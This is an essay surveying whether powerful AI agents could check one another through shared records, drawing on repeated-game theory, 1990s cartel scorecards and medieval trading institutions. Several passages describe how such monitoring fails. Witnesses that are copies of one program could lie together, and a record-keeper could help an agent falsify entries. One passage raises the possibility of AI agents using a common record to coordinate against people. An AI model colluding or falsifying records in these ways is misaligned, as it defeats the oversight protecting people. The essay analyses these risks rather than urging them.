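# Shared records and mutual checking among powerful AI agents

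## What mutual checking needs and what a shared record is

In mutual checking, agents of comparable strength observe, report and sanction each other, with no superior enforcer. Medieval merchants relied on forms of it, as do states that sign arms treaties. In debates about artificial intelligence, it is discussed as a way of living with many powerful AI agents, meaning programs that pursue tasks and act in the world with little supervision. Human inspectors may be unable to follow what such agents do, but other agents might be able to. However, checking an agent's conduct requires some account of that conduct, and it isn't obvious which agents would write the account, which would hold it, or why the others should believe it.

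In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (Wired, 2023), David Brin, an astrophysicist and science-fiction novelist, proposes one version of mutual checking among separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would carry a registration ID and keep a core part of itself, which Brin calls a Soul Kernel, in one identifiable piece of hardware, where others could query it to confirm the agent's identity. The agents would compete for rewards such as memory and processing power, which they would earn mainly by detecting and denouncing their peers' misdeeds. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complains that nearly everyone instead pictures future AI as the slave of a corporation, a blob that spreads without limit, or a single overlord.

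Brin's main reason is that legislatures and agencies work at a human pace. He expects them to lose track of machines that keep improving, whereas a rival machine can improve as fast as the one it watches. Brin (2026) also appeals to history, writing that the kind of competition found among lawyers, businesses and scientists is the only method that ever tamed human predators. Michael Anissimov, replying to an earlier version of the argument, objected that AIs might not care about an invitation to join civil society, since the human susceptibility to such invitations took millions of years to evolve. A commentary from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, grants the point but holds that nobody has to rely on gratitude if membership benefits the AIs enough. That reply depends entirely on incentives. An agent will behave if it expects the others to find out what it did and penalize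 it.

A registration ID can establish who an agent is, but it doesn't record what the agent has done. Brin considers putting IDs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, but prefers the Soul Kernel because cleverer machines might defeat the ledger. Neither device would supply a record of the agent's actions. His later book, *AIlien Minds* (2026), comes closer to addressing conduct. According to a summary by the AI model Claude, which Brin posted and praised as accurate in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026), distinct identities matter because they let agents build reputations. But a reputation is an account of past acts, and names and rewards alone don't settle what the agents would check each other against.

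### From an act to a sanction

Suppose agent A deletes agent B's files. Four things have to happen before A faces consequences. Some agent has to observe the deletion. Someone has to attribute it, which means establishing that A did it. Enough agents have to agree that it was a violation and not, say, a routine clear-out of abandoned files. And enough of them have to sanction A, for instance by refusing to work with it.

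A record helps most with observation. B may notice the loss at once, but an agent that first meets A next month did not see it happen, and without a record it can rely only on B's account.

A record helps with attribution only to the extent that its entries are tied to lasting identities. Brin's IDs are meant to provide such identities. In an interview with Techstrong TV (2026), he compared them to the licence in a driver's wallet and argued that nobody can hold a bad AI accountable if it does not exist as a distinct thing. Software is hard to identify this way because a program can copy itself, split, or run on many machines at once. One reader of Brin's blog asked how the scheme could work for an AI that has no hardware of its own. Discarding an identity must also carry a penalty. In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of the theory of large-group cooperation, the economist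 Alexander Wolitzky explains that a cheat on a trading website who can quit and rejoin under a new name never does worse than a newcomer. One remedy is to give every newcomer poor terms for a while, so that cheats lose something by rejoining.

Agents can fail to agree even when they have all seen the same events. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models two buyers who deal with one seller. The seller can save the cost of proper delivery by short-changing one of them, and both buyers see exactly what was delivered. But each buyer judges by its own private standards whether a delivery broke the contract, and neither can predict the other's verdict. This matters because only a joint boycott deters the seller. Suppose the price is 10, the delivery cost is 6 and the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one, is 0.9. Serving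 both buyers honestly for two rounds is worth 15.2 to the seller. Cheating one buyer and losing only that buyer's next purchase is worth 17.6, so a boycott by one buyer doesn't deter cheating. If both buyers stay away in the second round, cheating is worth only 14, less than honest service.

Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the buyers need an institution that classifies acts as wrongful or not wrongful and gives a single verdict that both buyers know, and know the other knows. A better record of deliveries would not help them, because they already observe deliveries perfectly. This is a problem for Brin, who thinks it an advantage that nobody has to define misconduct in advance. Humans would supply the standard at first, but he hopes the scheme will keep working after humans have fallen behind the agents, and by then the agents would need a common standard of their own. Brin does accept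 a reader's remark that competitive games need rules and referees.

A record can help each agent judge whether the others will join in a sanction, but it cannot impose the sanction itself. If it covers sanctions as well as offences, it can also show which agents did not take part.

### Shared, uncontrolled and complete

A shared record is an account of past conduct that all the checking agents can read, and that each knows the others can read. A record is uncontrolled if no party whose conduct it describes can alter, delete, withhold or forge it alone. A record is complete if it contains everything that belonged in it, which is separate from whether its entries have been altered.

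A record can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. A restaurant's page on the review site Yelp is shared, since diners can all read it and know that other diners can. It is incomplete because many diners never post, and the restaurant has some control over it. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, notes that restaurants sometimes bribe customers to erase bad reviews, and he treats this as a power to delete. An inspector who makes a few surprise visits a year and locks the notes in a private safe has an uncontrolled record that is neither shared nor complete. A company whose servers log every action of its AI agents, in files that only its staff can open or edit, has a record that is complete as long as the staff don't alter it, but is neither shared nor uncontrolled.

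Pei's theorem illustrates how much harm players can do by controlling their own records, even without forgery. In his model, a large population of players meet in random pairs. Each encounter produces a signal about what a player did, which that player may then erase. The next partner sees the remaining signals but not the number of encounters, so an erased encounter looks the same as one that never happened. If players live long enough and cheating is always the better choice within a single encounter, they cheat almost all the time, however patient they are.

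A player who can erase entries can always keep today's record, so the player's prospects never get worse. Players therefore don't cooperate to avoid a bad entry, but only when a good entry would noticeably improve their prospects. Such improvements can happen only a limited number of times. Once a player's record is as good as it can get, the player cheats from then on. In a long-lived population, either a large share of players have reached that point or those with worse records gain too little from improving them to cooperate. Some cooperation survives among players with middling lifespans, provided that a player gives up less by cooperating with a cheat than with a cooperator.

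Records can also have gaps when nothing has been erased. Pei cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that only 0.07% of reviews on the auction site eBay were negative, although a far larger share of buyers were dissatisfied. Fear of retaliation probably explains some of this difference. Wolitzky reports that in 2006 and 2007, when eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers tended to post their ratings soon after the buyer did, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers. Agents that check each other as equals would be in the same position as those earlier buyers, because the other agent could retaliate.

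### When punishment deters

Game theorists study these problems with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain from cheating, and the victim loses *l*. In a single round, cheating is better whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 0 each.

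Repetition changes this if cheating today costs something tomorrow. Let both players cooperate until one of them cheats, and after that let both cheat forever. Write δ for the discount factor. A player who always cooperates gets 1 now, δ for the next round, δ² for the one after, and so on, a sum that comes to 1/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 1 + g now and 0 from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

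1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

For g = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Permanent punishment then deters any player who values the next round at least a third as much as the current one, which requires only modest patience. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, among many other outcomes, in a repeated game. Wolitzky points out that the patience this kind of punishment requires need not rise with the number of players.

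All of this assumes that everyone sees every act. Suppose instead that each act of cheating is detected with probability q, that everyone learns of a detected cheat at the same time, and that honest play is never mistaken for cheating. The threshold becomes g/(g + q). If g is still 0.5 and one cheat in four is detected, the required discount factor doubles from one third to two thirds.

When partners change every round, even a very crude record can replace direct observation of a partner's past behavior. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) give each player a single number, the count of times that player has been recorded as cheating. Some honest acts are recorded as cheating by mistake. Two strangers cooperate if both their counts are below a set limit. This sustains cooperation only if the gain from cheating a cooperator, g, is less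 than *l*/(1 + *l*), where *l* is the victim's loss. With g = 0.5, the loss must exceed 1. At a loss of 2.5, about 71% of players can cooperate in the limit where lives are long and errors rare. So even an honest record that every partner consults leaves many players outside the cooperating group.

### Who saw it, and who knows that they saw it

Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of what was done, even if it is noisy. An example is a pollution meter in a river that every factory on the bank can read. Noise alone need not ruin cooperation. Wolitzky describes a folk theorem for public monitoring which requires, roughly, that the signal let players tell one player's deviation from another's. The river meter fails this attribution requirement because it rises in the same way whichever factory dumps. The problem gets worse in a large group, where the amount of information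 per player matters. One meter for a thousand factories provides hardly any information about each, while a log with an entry for each factory adds information as the group grows.

Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal of what the others did and does not see the others' signals. Violations can be missed, and even an agent that saw A delete the files doesn't know whether anyone else saw it. If it punishes A on its own, onlookers who saw nothing may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack.

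The agents lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a sanction works only if four of five agents join in, and each agent privately sees a given violation with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An agent that saw the violation can calculate a probability of about 0.82 that at least three of the other four saw it too. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three saw it (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.41) and that all four did (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

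The others must act as well as see the violation, and each will act only if it expects the rest to. Suppose an agent that saw the violation acts nine times in ten. Each of the others then both sees and acts with probability 0.72, and the chance that at least three of the four do so falls from 0.82 to about 0.69. An agent that wants 75% confidence before it risks a failed sanction would now stay out. Once the others anticipate its absence, their own estimates fall too, and the sanction can collapse even when all five agents saw the violation themselves.

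If the violation is recorded in one entry that all five have read, and all of them know that all have read it, nobody has to estimate who saw what, and the 0.82 becomes 1. The agents might still all expect each other to do nothing, which no record can rule out. Private messages over an unreliable channel don't achieve quite the same thing, because whoever sends the last confirmation can't be sure that it arrived. Access to a shared record isn't enough either, because an entry that nobody reads is not common knowledge.

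Whether real agents need shared records is partly an empirical question. The evidence comes from cartels, merchant communities, missile treaties, nuclear monitoring, public computer logs, programs that read each other's code, AI agents that encountered cheating by their peers, a message board that 1,200 AI agents built, and proposed logs for agents that work across organisations. Shared records may be necessary, so that mutual checking fails wherever they are missing or the watched agents control them. They may instead be replaceable, if agents can get the same effect from direct observation, retaliation that spreads from partner to partner, or commitments that others can verify. Or they may be harmful. Brin (2024) has faith in transparency, but warns in *The futility of hiding* that a conformist majority can use shared visibility to bully dissidents. A group of AI agents with a common record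 might also use it to coordinate against the people the record was supposed to protect.

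## Cartels whose members cannot see each other's prices

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to keep prices high or divide up a market. Most countries outlaw such agreements, so a member whose partners cheat can't take them to court. The firms have to detect and punish cheating themselves, which makes cartels a real-world example of mutual checking among strong rivals. Economists know much about cartels because competition authorities publish detailed accounts of the ones they break up. Cartels hurt customers, who pay less when a member cheats, but the firms face the same difficulties as groups with better aims.

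In 1964 the economist George Stigler described the main difficulty, which is secret price cuts. In many industrial markets a seller agrees its price with each buyer in private, so a cartel member can take customers from its partners by offering a discount they never see. Each partner sees only its own sales, which might have fallen because someone cheated or because buyers needed less that month. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) points out that firms with low sales may then suspect a price cut while the others suspect nothing. Economists call this situation private monitoring, and for decades they could not say in general how much cooperation it allows.

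### Why a firm ignores its own alarm

Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) explain in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* why the threat of permanent punishment fails when signals are private and independent.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn 1 a month when both charge the agreed price and 0 when both undercut it. If only one undercuts, it earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9. If each firm could see everything the other did, the threat of permanent punishment would sustain the agreement at any discount factor of at least one third. Instead, each firm gets a good or bad signal about the other every month. The signal is wrong one time in ten, and A's errors are independent of B's.

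Suppose A charges the agreed price in the first month and gets a bad signal about B. A expected B to cooperate, so A puts the signal down to chance. Since A cooperated too, B had only a 10% chance of a false alarm about A. A therefore thinks it 90% likely that B saw nothing wrong and will go on cooperating.

Now A has to decide whether to carry out the threat. If A undercuts from the second month on, it expects to earn 1.35 in that month (1.5 with probability 0.9). B will then probably get a bad signal and undercut too, so A earns little after that, and its discounted total is about 1.48. A does better by delaying the punishment. If it charges the agreed price for one more month and starts undercutting in the third, its total is about 2.05.

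B can make the same calculation. If A won't act on a bad signal from the first month, B can undercut that month without being punished. A won't carry out the threat because it is confident that B is honest, but without the threat B has no reason to be honest.

More accurate signals don't solve this problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, A would be 99% sure that B had seen nothing. A published market figure that is just as unreliable works differently because both firms read it. After a bad figure, each firm expects the other to start undercutting, and neither wants to be the only one charging the high price. They will carry out the punishment even if both are confident that nobody cheated, because each knows what the other has seen.

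Jehiel and Samuelson also recount a more general result by Hitoshi Matsushima. It assumes that signals are independent, that players don't randomise, and that each player always acts the same way when they hold the same beliefs about what the others have seen. Under those assumptions, players can only repeat what they would do in a single encounter, so the members of a cartel would always compete.

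Theorists have solved this problem by dropping one assumption or another. If the two firms' signals are almost the same, A can infer from a bad signal that B probably got one too, and punishment makes sense again. Randomising can also work. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of being a permanent cheat from the start. After a bad signal, A puts the chance that B is a permanent cheat at 69%, which gives A a good reason to undercut. The drawback is that some firms cheat from the start. A third approach uses belief-free equilibria, in which each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and cheating. A doesn't need to guess what B saw, because both choices are equally good for A regardless.

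It is doubtful that real agents would behave this way. An indifferent firm neither gains nor loses by punishing after bad signals and cooperating after good ones. If its manager dislikes price wars even slightly, the firm will cooperate whatever the signal was. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proves that small private differences in preferences of this kind eliminate every belief-free equilibrium in which players respond to independent private signals. If players also have a public signal, those who don't randomise respond only to the public signal. This argument does not apply if the private signals are slightly correlated. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, raises the separate problem that these equilibria are not robust to small changes in how opponents behave.

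Laboratory subjects are more forgiving than the theory predicts. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas with correlated private signals against a control with independent ones. Many subjects with correlated signals used strategies that accounted for the correlation. As a group, they still cooperated no more than the control group, because the control group was more lenient.

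Jehiel and Samuelson's solution gives players a record of how other pairs behaved in earlier games. The record lists actions but not what each player saw at the time, and the players sort past situations into a few rough classes, such as "nobody has cheated yet" and "somebody has cheated". The players see that cooperation is more common in the first class and conclude that cheating would provoke their partner. They are partly mistaken, because their partner sees only noisy signals and can't react to the act itself. Under some conditions, this mistake is enough to sustain cooperation.

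### Cooperation through private signals alone

These results left open whether patient players could cooperate under general private monitoring without messages. In 2002 the economist Michihiro Kandori called this "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2011) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that they can. His theorem covers any number of players and does not require a public randomising device, such as a coin toss that everybody sees. Sugaya (2022) published a two-player version under the same title.

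The theorem requires players to be patient enough, and how patient depends on the game and the signals. It must also be possible to vary each player's payoff separately, so that the group can punish one player without treating everyone alike. Sugaya's stated condition on signals is that each player can receive at least twice as many different signals as the total number of actions available to all players. For two firms that each choose between two prices, that is eight signals, although he notes that his proof needs only six. A signal that is only good or bad is therefore too coarse for his proof. The theorem holds "generically", meaning for all but exceptional combinations of signal probabilities.

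The players divide time into long review phases. At the start of each phase, every player chooses either a generous or a harsh strategy toward one particular other player. With three firms, A's choice would determine how well B does, B's how well C does, and C's how well A does. Both strategies are equally good for the player choosing between them, so A loses nothing by punishing B with a switch from generous to harsh at the end of a phase if its signals about B were unfavorable.

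Long phases help because many weak signals add up to strong evidence. Suppose a daily signal comes out bad 45% of the time when a partner is honest and 55% of the time when the partner cheats. One day's signal is very weak evidence. Over a year, an honest partner produces about 164 bad days and one who cheats every day produces about 201, with typical random variation of about 10 either way, so a firm can usually tell them apart. But no firm punishes another until the year is over, which is one reason the firms have to be patient.

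The firms also have to communicate within each phase. At the start they tell each other which strategies they have chosen, and at the end they report what they observed. They can't send messages, so they do this through their actions. A firm might hold its price down for several weeks to announce a harsh phase, and the others would have to infer this from their own noisy sales. They may misread the signal, and the firm that sent it doesn't know whether they have. Much of the proof deals with such errors, and the full version has 53 sections.

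Sugaya's theorem shows that cooperation doesn't strictly require a shared record, but it is much weaker evidence that agents without one would cooperate in practice. The players must all follow the same intricate strategy, including the length of the phases and the code for messages, and the theorem doesn't show how they would agree on it. Capable AI agents might manage the calculations more easily than sales managers would, but they would still have to agree on a strategy. The strategy also relies on the players being indifferent at the start of each phase. Barton's impossibility result doesn't refute the theorem, because that result depends on independent signals and Sugaya allows correlated ones.

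### Reports that nobody can verify

Real firms have limited patience, so in *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) hold the discount factor fixed and study what Stigler's firms gain from talking. The firms exchange cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify, such as a claim to have sold 400 tons this month. Under some conditions, firms that do this can come close to perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without communication falls short of it by a definite margin.

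Unverifiable claims about sales are useful, even though a firm that undercuts could lie, because the firms can compare them. The firms' sales tend to rise and fall together while everyone charges the agreed price, but become less closely related when one firm undercuts. A mismatch between two firms' sales figures may therefore reveal a lot about cheating even when a single figure reveals almost nothing.

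*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) gives a numerical example. Two players each earn 1 per unit of time if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gains an extra 1, and the victim loses 1. From time to time each player privately receives a signal. If both cooperate, each player receives signals at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. If one cheats, the rate is 0.205, a difference far too small to base a punishment on. But the rate of signals that only one player receives rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

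With an interest rate of 5%, if the players can't talk, the only equilibrium is permanent cheating, which earns them 0. If they can report whether they received a signal, and they treat disagreement between the reports as bad news, they can each earn about 0.89 out of a possible 1, provided they can adjust their actions quickly enough.

Honest reporting is in each player's interest because disagreement between their reports leads to punishment. A player who has cooperated and received a signal can be 97.5% sure that the other player received one too, and a player who has just cheated can still be about 76% sure. In both cases lying makes a mismatch more likely, so a cheater has no good way to hide its cheating.

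Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extend the argument to any number of players. Each period, the players publicly report their signals and combine the reports into a single score, and a low score makes punishment more likely. The scheme requires signals that are closely related when everyone cooperates and less so when someone cheats. In one of their examples, signals become more alike when someone cheats, and communication doesn't help. Communication also adds nothing when all players already see the same signals, provided they can coordinate on some public event, such as a coin toss.

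These results are consistent with Sugaya's theorem, which holds the quality of the signals fixed and describes what happens as players become more and more patient. Awaya and Krishna instead fix the players' patience and consider signals too poor for such players to cooperate by watching alone. In Awaya's example, the impossibility proof works at any interest rate above 3%. Below that, the players care enough about the future for the slight difference in their signals to matter, and the proof no longer rules out cooperation without talk. So whether agents need to pool their observations depends on how good those observations are relative to the agents' patience.

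### Reports as a substitute for a record

When players announce their observations in public, the announcements become a shared record. Matsushima and Kandori construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and prove folk theorems for such games. Olivier Compte published a similar result in the same year. With public reports, players no longer have to guess what the others saw. Having to guess made punishment fail in the example of A and B.

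The players write this record themselves, so they need a reason not to falsify it. Matsushima and Kandori make each player's future payoff independent of that player's own report. A's report can affect how the group treats B and C, but never how it treats A. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, point out that this leaves players indifferent between honest and false reports. The paper gives conditions under which every lie that matters would lower the liar's payoff by at least some fixed amount, and proves a folk theorem under this stricter requirement.

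Matsushima and Kandori's result also requires at least three players, because the other players' private signals must make it possible to tell which of any two suspects cheated. Awaya and Krishna's method works with two firms because a mismatch between their reports can trigger punishment without identifying the cheat, so the honest firm suffers too.

In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (1996), Ben-Porath and Kahneman study how many witnesses a group needs when only some players can observe each member. Those observers see exactly what the player did, the rest see nothing, and anyone can make public announcements. They show that if every player has at least two observers, then as players become very patient, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure on its own.

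If only B sees what A does, the others can't rely on B's account. B might invent an offence, or keep quiet about a real one in return for a favour. With two observers, the group can compare their announcements. If the announcements differ, one of the observers lied, and the group can penalise both if it can't tell which. For AI agents, this would be a much lighter requirement than a complete log that everyone can read. But an equilibrium of this kind only has to withstand one player deviating at a time, so it doesn't protect against two witnesses who agree to lie together, which is a serious gap if the witnesses are, for example, copies of the same program.

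Observers may also have little reason to watch, particularly if they expect everyone to behave and watching takes effort or money. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, show that public announcements can sustain cooperation even then. Aoyagi (2005) instead studies a mediator who collects reports privately from the players, under rules that make honest reporting worthwhile. Real cartels have used both members and outsiders to collect reports.

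### How real cartels kept their records

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. Its five main producers ran a worldwide cartel from the early 1990s until mid-1995. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the cartel's methods, drawing mainly on decisions of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The firms agreed on prices and on a sales quota for each firm. In July 1992, they decided to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by the end of September and to $1.20 by the end of December. But buyers and sellers typically negotiated prices one to one, so the firms monitored quantities instead. The quotas for 1992 ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto.

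Each firm phoned or mailed its sales volumes to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of Ajinomoto, the cartel's largest member. He compiled them into monthly "scorecards", and the cartel handed out the resulting spreadsheet at its quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs. The shared record therefore relied on figures that each firm reported about itself.

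Some members falsified their entries. Cheil later told the Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose own employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo included the instruction "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Harrington and Skrzypacz nevertheless judge the agreement to have been largely successful. The record evidently worked well enough for this group, at least for a few years, even though the members partly controlled it.

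The citric acid cartel, which operated over roughly the same period, had a similar system with a stronger outside check. Each of its five members had a fixed market share. Four of them reported their monthly sales to an executive of the fifth, Hoffmann-La Roche, who added that company's figures and passed the results back by telephone. Hoffmann-La Roche therefore saw the others' numbers before submitting its own, but independent Swiss auditors checked the reported sales. A firm that exceeded its share in one year had to buy from the others in the next. At a meeting in November 1991, the cartel decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and the purchase seems to have gone ahead. The members' actual production stayed very close to the plan.

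Vitamin producers met quarterly to compare their market shares with their quotas, and Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that they exchanged sales data as often as once a week. These practices are much older than the chemical cartels of the 1990s. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 required each country's output to be established every month. A country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton over its quota and received $2 for each ton under it.

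Compensation of this kind makes enforcement easier because the members only have to compare a firm's sales with its quota. A firm above its quota has to pay whether it undercut its partners or was lucky with its customers, so the members never have to agree on whether it cheated. An earlier paper by Harrington and Skrzypacz, *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales*, suggests that it also matters who is punished. In a class of markets with secret prices and public sales, punishments that fall equally on all firms can't sustain any collusion, but payments from firms above quota to the others can.

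It is still puzzling that firms reported their sales honestly when a higher figure could cost them money. Part of the explanation is that firms can compare the sum of their reports with the size of the market. If everyone knows that customers bought 100,000 tons but the reports add up to only 97,000, everyone knows that somebody has hidden 3,000 tons, even if nobody knows who. The threat of a general price war can then keep the firms honest. This check is weaker when the size of the market is uncertain. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that truthful reports combined with compensating payments can still form an equilibrium as long as demand isn't too volatile.

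Another reason, according to Spector, is that lies eventually came to light. In several cartels, reliable sales information became available about a year late, from audits, annual reports or trade statistics. Members of a copper-tube cartel could compare reports with import figures, and a cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, used Japanese export statistics. Once such data appear, a false sales report is obvious, whereas a price cut may still look like an ordinary shift in demand. The cartel can therefore threaten a price war over any lie, and if the threat works, it never has to start one. In Spector's model, firms can under some conditions keep prices near the monopoly level only if they exchange early reports, even though the true figures come out later anyway. The early reports let them correct their market shares quickly instead of falling into a price war.

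Three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics, hired an outside record-keeper. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, stored the cartel's founding agreement of 1971 on its own premises. It also collected and processed the producers' commercial data, sent them the results and organised their meetings. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand €1,000 in 2003, and the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the decision in 2008. An outside custodian makes it harder for any one member to alter or withhold the record, but a member can still leave sales out of the figures it sends in. To catch such omissions, the Swiss auditors of the citric acid cartel checked members' reports against other evidence.

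In these cases, groups of large firms with strong reasons to distrust each other repeatedly chose to build a common account of sales, at the risk of leaving evidence for prosecutors. We can't conclude from this that cartels need records. Authorities find it easier to prosecute a cartel that keeps spreadsheets and holds regular meetings, so the published decisions may overrepresent well-documented cartels.

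Competition authorities generally object when firms exchange individual figures. But *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) explains that firms may legally exchange aggregate figures, perhaps through a third party. The law allows this kind of record on the reasoning that collusion is difficult if nobody can identify the firm that cut its price.

### When more information helps the cheat

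Better information can make cheating easier to detect, but it can also make cheating more profitable. Spector summarises Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) as showing that precise information about competitors' actions can help a firm find profitable opportunities to deviate, and so increase its incentive to break the agreement.

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, have agreed to stay out of each other's home countries. Demand in B's country varies, and slow and busy months are equally likely. A could earn an extra 2 by selling there secretly in a slow month, or an extra 10 in a busy one. Doing so would end the agreement and cost A future profits worth 7. When A doesn't know what kind of month it is, it expects to gain 6 and lose 7 by breaking the agreement, so it stays out. If the cartel circulates figures that reveal the state of B's market, A can wait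 for a busy month and gain 10, so the prospect of losing 7 no longer deters it.

In this example, A's breach comes to light whether or not the firms share their figures, so sharing them doesn't help enforcement. Where breaches would otherwise go unnoticed, the cartel has to weigh better detection against the risk that members will use the shared figures to cheat more effectively. Privacy doesn't always help the cartel, and Awaya and Krishna (2019) cite another paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky that gives conditions under which private monitoring can't support better outcomes than perfect observation of everyone's actions.

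The contents and timing of a record therefore matter as well as its accuracy. If an auditor saw every figure but told the members only which firms had exceeded their quotas, and only after the month had ended, the members could still enforce the quotas, but A would learn much less about when to enter B's market.

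## Merchants and strangers in large trading communities

A cartel has a handful of members who deal with each other for years. In a community of a thousand traders, two members may meet once and not again for a very long time, so a trader who is cheated may never get a chance to retaliate. The cheat's future partners have to retaliate instead, although they didn't see the offence and lost nothing by it. Medieval merchants faced this problem whenever they dealt with foreigners, and economists have used the merchants' solutions as models of enforcement without a state.

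### A judge who records unpaid judgments

The Champagne fairs took place six times a year in four French towns and dominated European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A seller who supplied poor goods might be far away by the time the buyer found out.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show that traders can stay honest even if any two of them rarely meet, provided each knows whether the next partner misbehaved in the previous round. A trader who cheats has to let the next partner cheat in return, and the community then treats the matter as settled. If honest trade earns each side 1, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 1.5 while the victim loses 0.5, this arrangement keeps trade honest at any discount factor of at least one third. The minimum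 is the same for two firms that deal only with each other and see everything the other does. But if traders know nothing about their partners' past and nothing they do can affect their later encounters, they always cheat.

Telling everyone about every trade would be expensive, so the model has a judge who keeps a very short record. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, and either may cheat. A victim can pay to complain, but only if they paid for the query. The judge always discovers the truth and awards damages, but has no power to collect them. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the debt permanently, and honest merchants refuse to deal with the cheat from then on.

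In the most demanding of the paper's numerical examples, honest trade earns each side 1 and cheating earns 7. A query costs one third and a complaint costs 3. Half the value of any payment disappears in the transfer, perhaps because the merchant has to sell land to raise the money. The discount factor is 0.9. Damages of 3 just cover the victim's cost of complaining, and the cheat has to give up 6 to pay them, which cancels the extra gain from cheating. The cheat is just willing to pay, because access to honest trade in all later rounds is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6. Lower damages would make cheating profitable and leave victims with no reason to complain, while higher damages would make the cheat abandon the fairs.

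The rule about queries gives merchants a selfish reason to consult the record, because a partner will cheat a merchant who skipped the query and so can't complain later. Each merchant who checks also helps enforce the boycott that protects everyone else. The record needs only one kind of entry, for merchants who cheated and haven't paid. Those who pay have a clean record, and nobody has to know the details of the case.

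The judge can alter this record alone, which no merchant can do. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. They assume the judge would carry out the threat and the victim couldn't warn anybody. There is still an equilibrium without extortion, because merchants expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand at every later trade. A merchant who pays therefore has no future profits to protect, and does best to cheat the current partner and ignore the judgment. Merchants refuse instead, since that loses them only one round of trade. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses the fee for the round they miss.

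Refusing is better as long as cheating once, minus the cost of the query, earns no more than trading honestly in all later rounds. In the example, resisting this kind of extortion lowers the largest temptation that the system can withstand only modestly, from 7 to about 6.3.

Milgrom and colleagues think it would be hardest to stop a merchant with an unpaid judgment from paying the judge to conceal it. The merchant could then cheat a stranger who had paid for honest information, ignore the new judgment too, and share the proceeds with the judge. The paper doesn't solve this problem, which is a serious weakness in any scheme that relies on one trusted record-keeper. In a scheme for AI agents, an agent that can't falsify a record alone may still be able to do so with the record-keeper's help.

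### The dispute over the medieval evidence

Merchants might also manage without a judge by writing to each other. The economic historian Avner Greif argued this in papers from 1989 onwards about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded documents in a synagogue. The merchants relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could easily lie about the price. In Greif's account, the traders formed a coalition and hired agents from within it. They wrote to each other about who had cheated, and if an agent cheated one member, the others refused to employ him. The record was therefore spread across many traders' letters, and no official kept all of it.

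Historians have challenged both cases. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens held court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could bring complaints. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and the church also ran courts, and foreign merchants sometimes chose to use them. In 1278, for example, a Florentine merchant declared before the mayor's court in Provins that a debtor had paid him.

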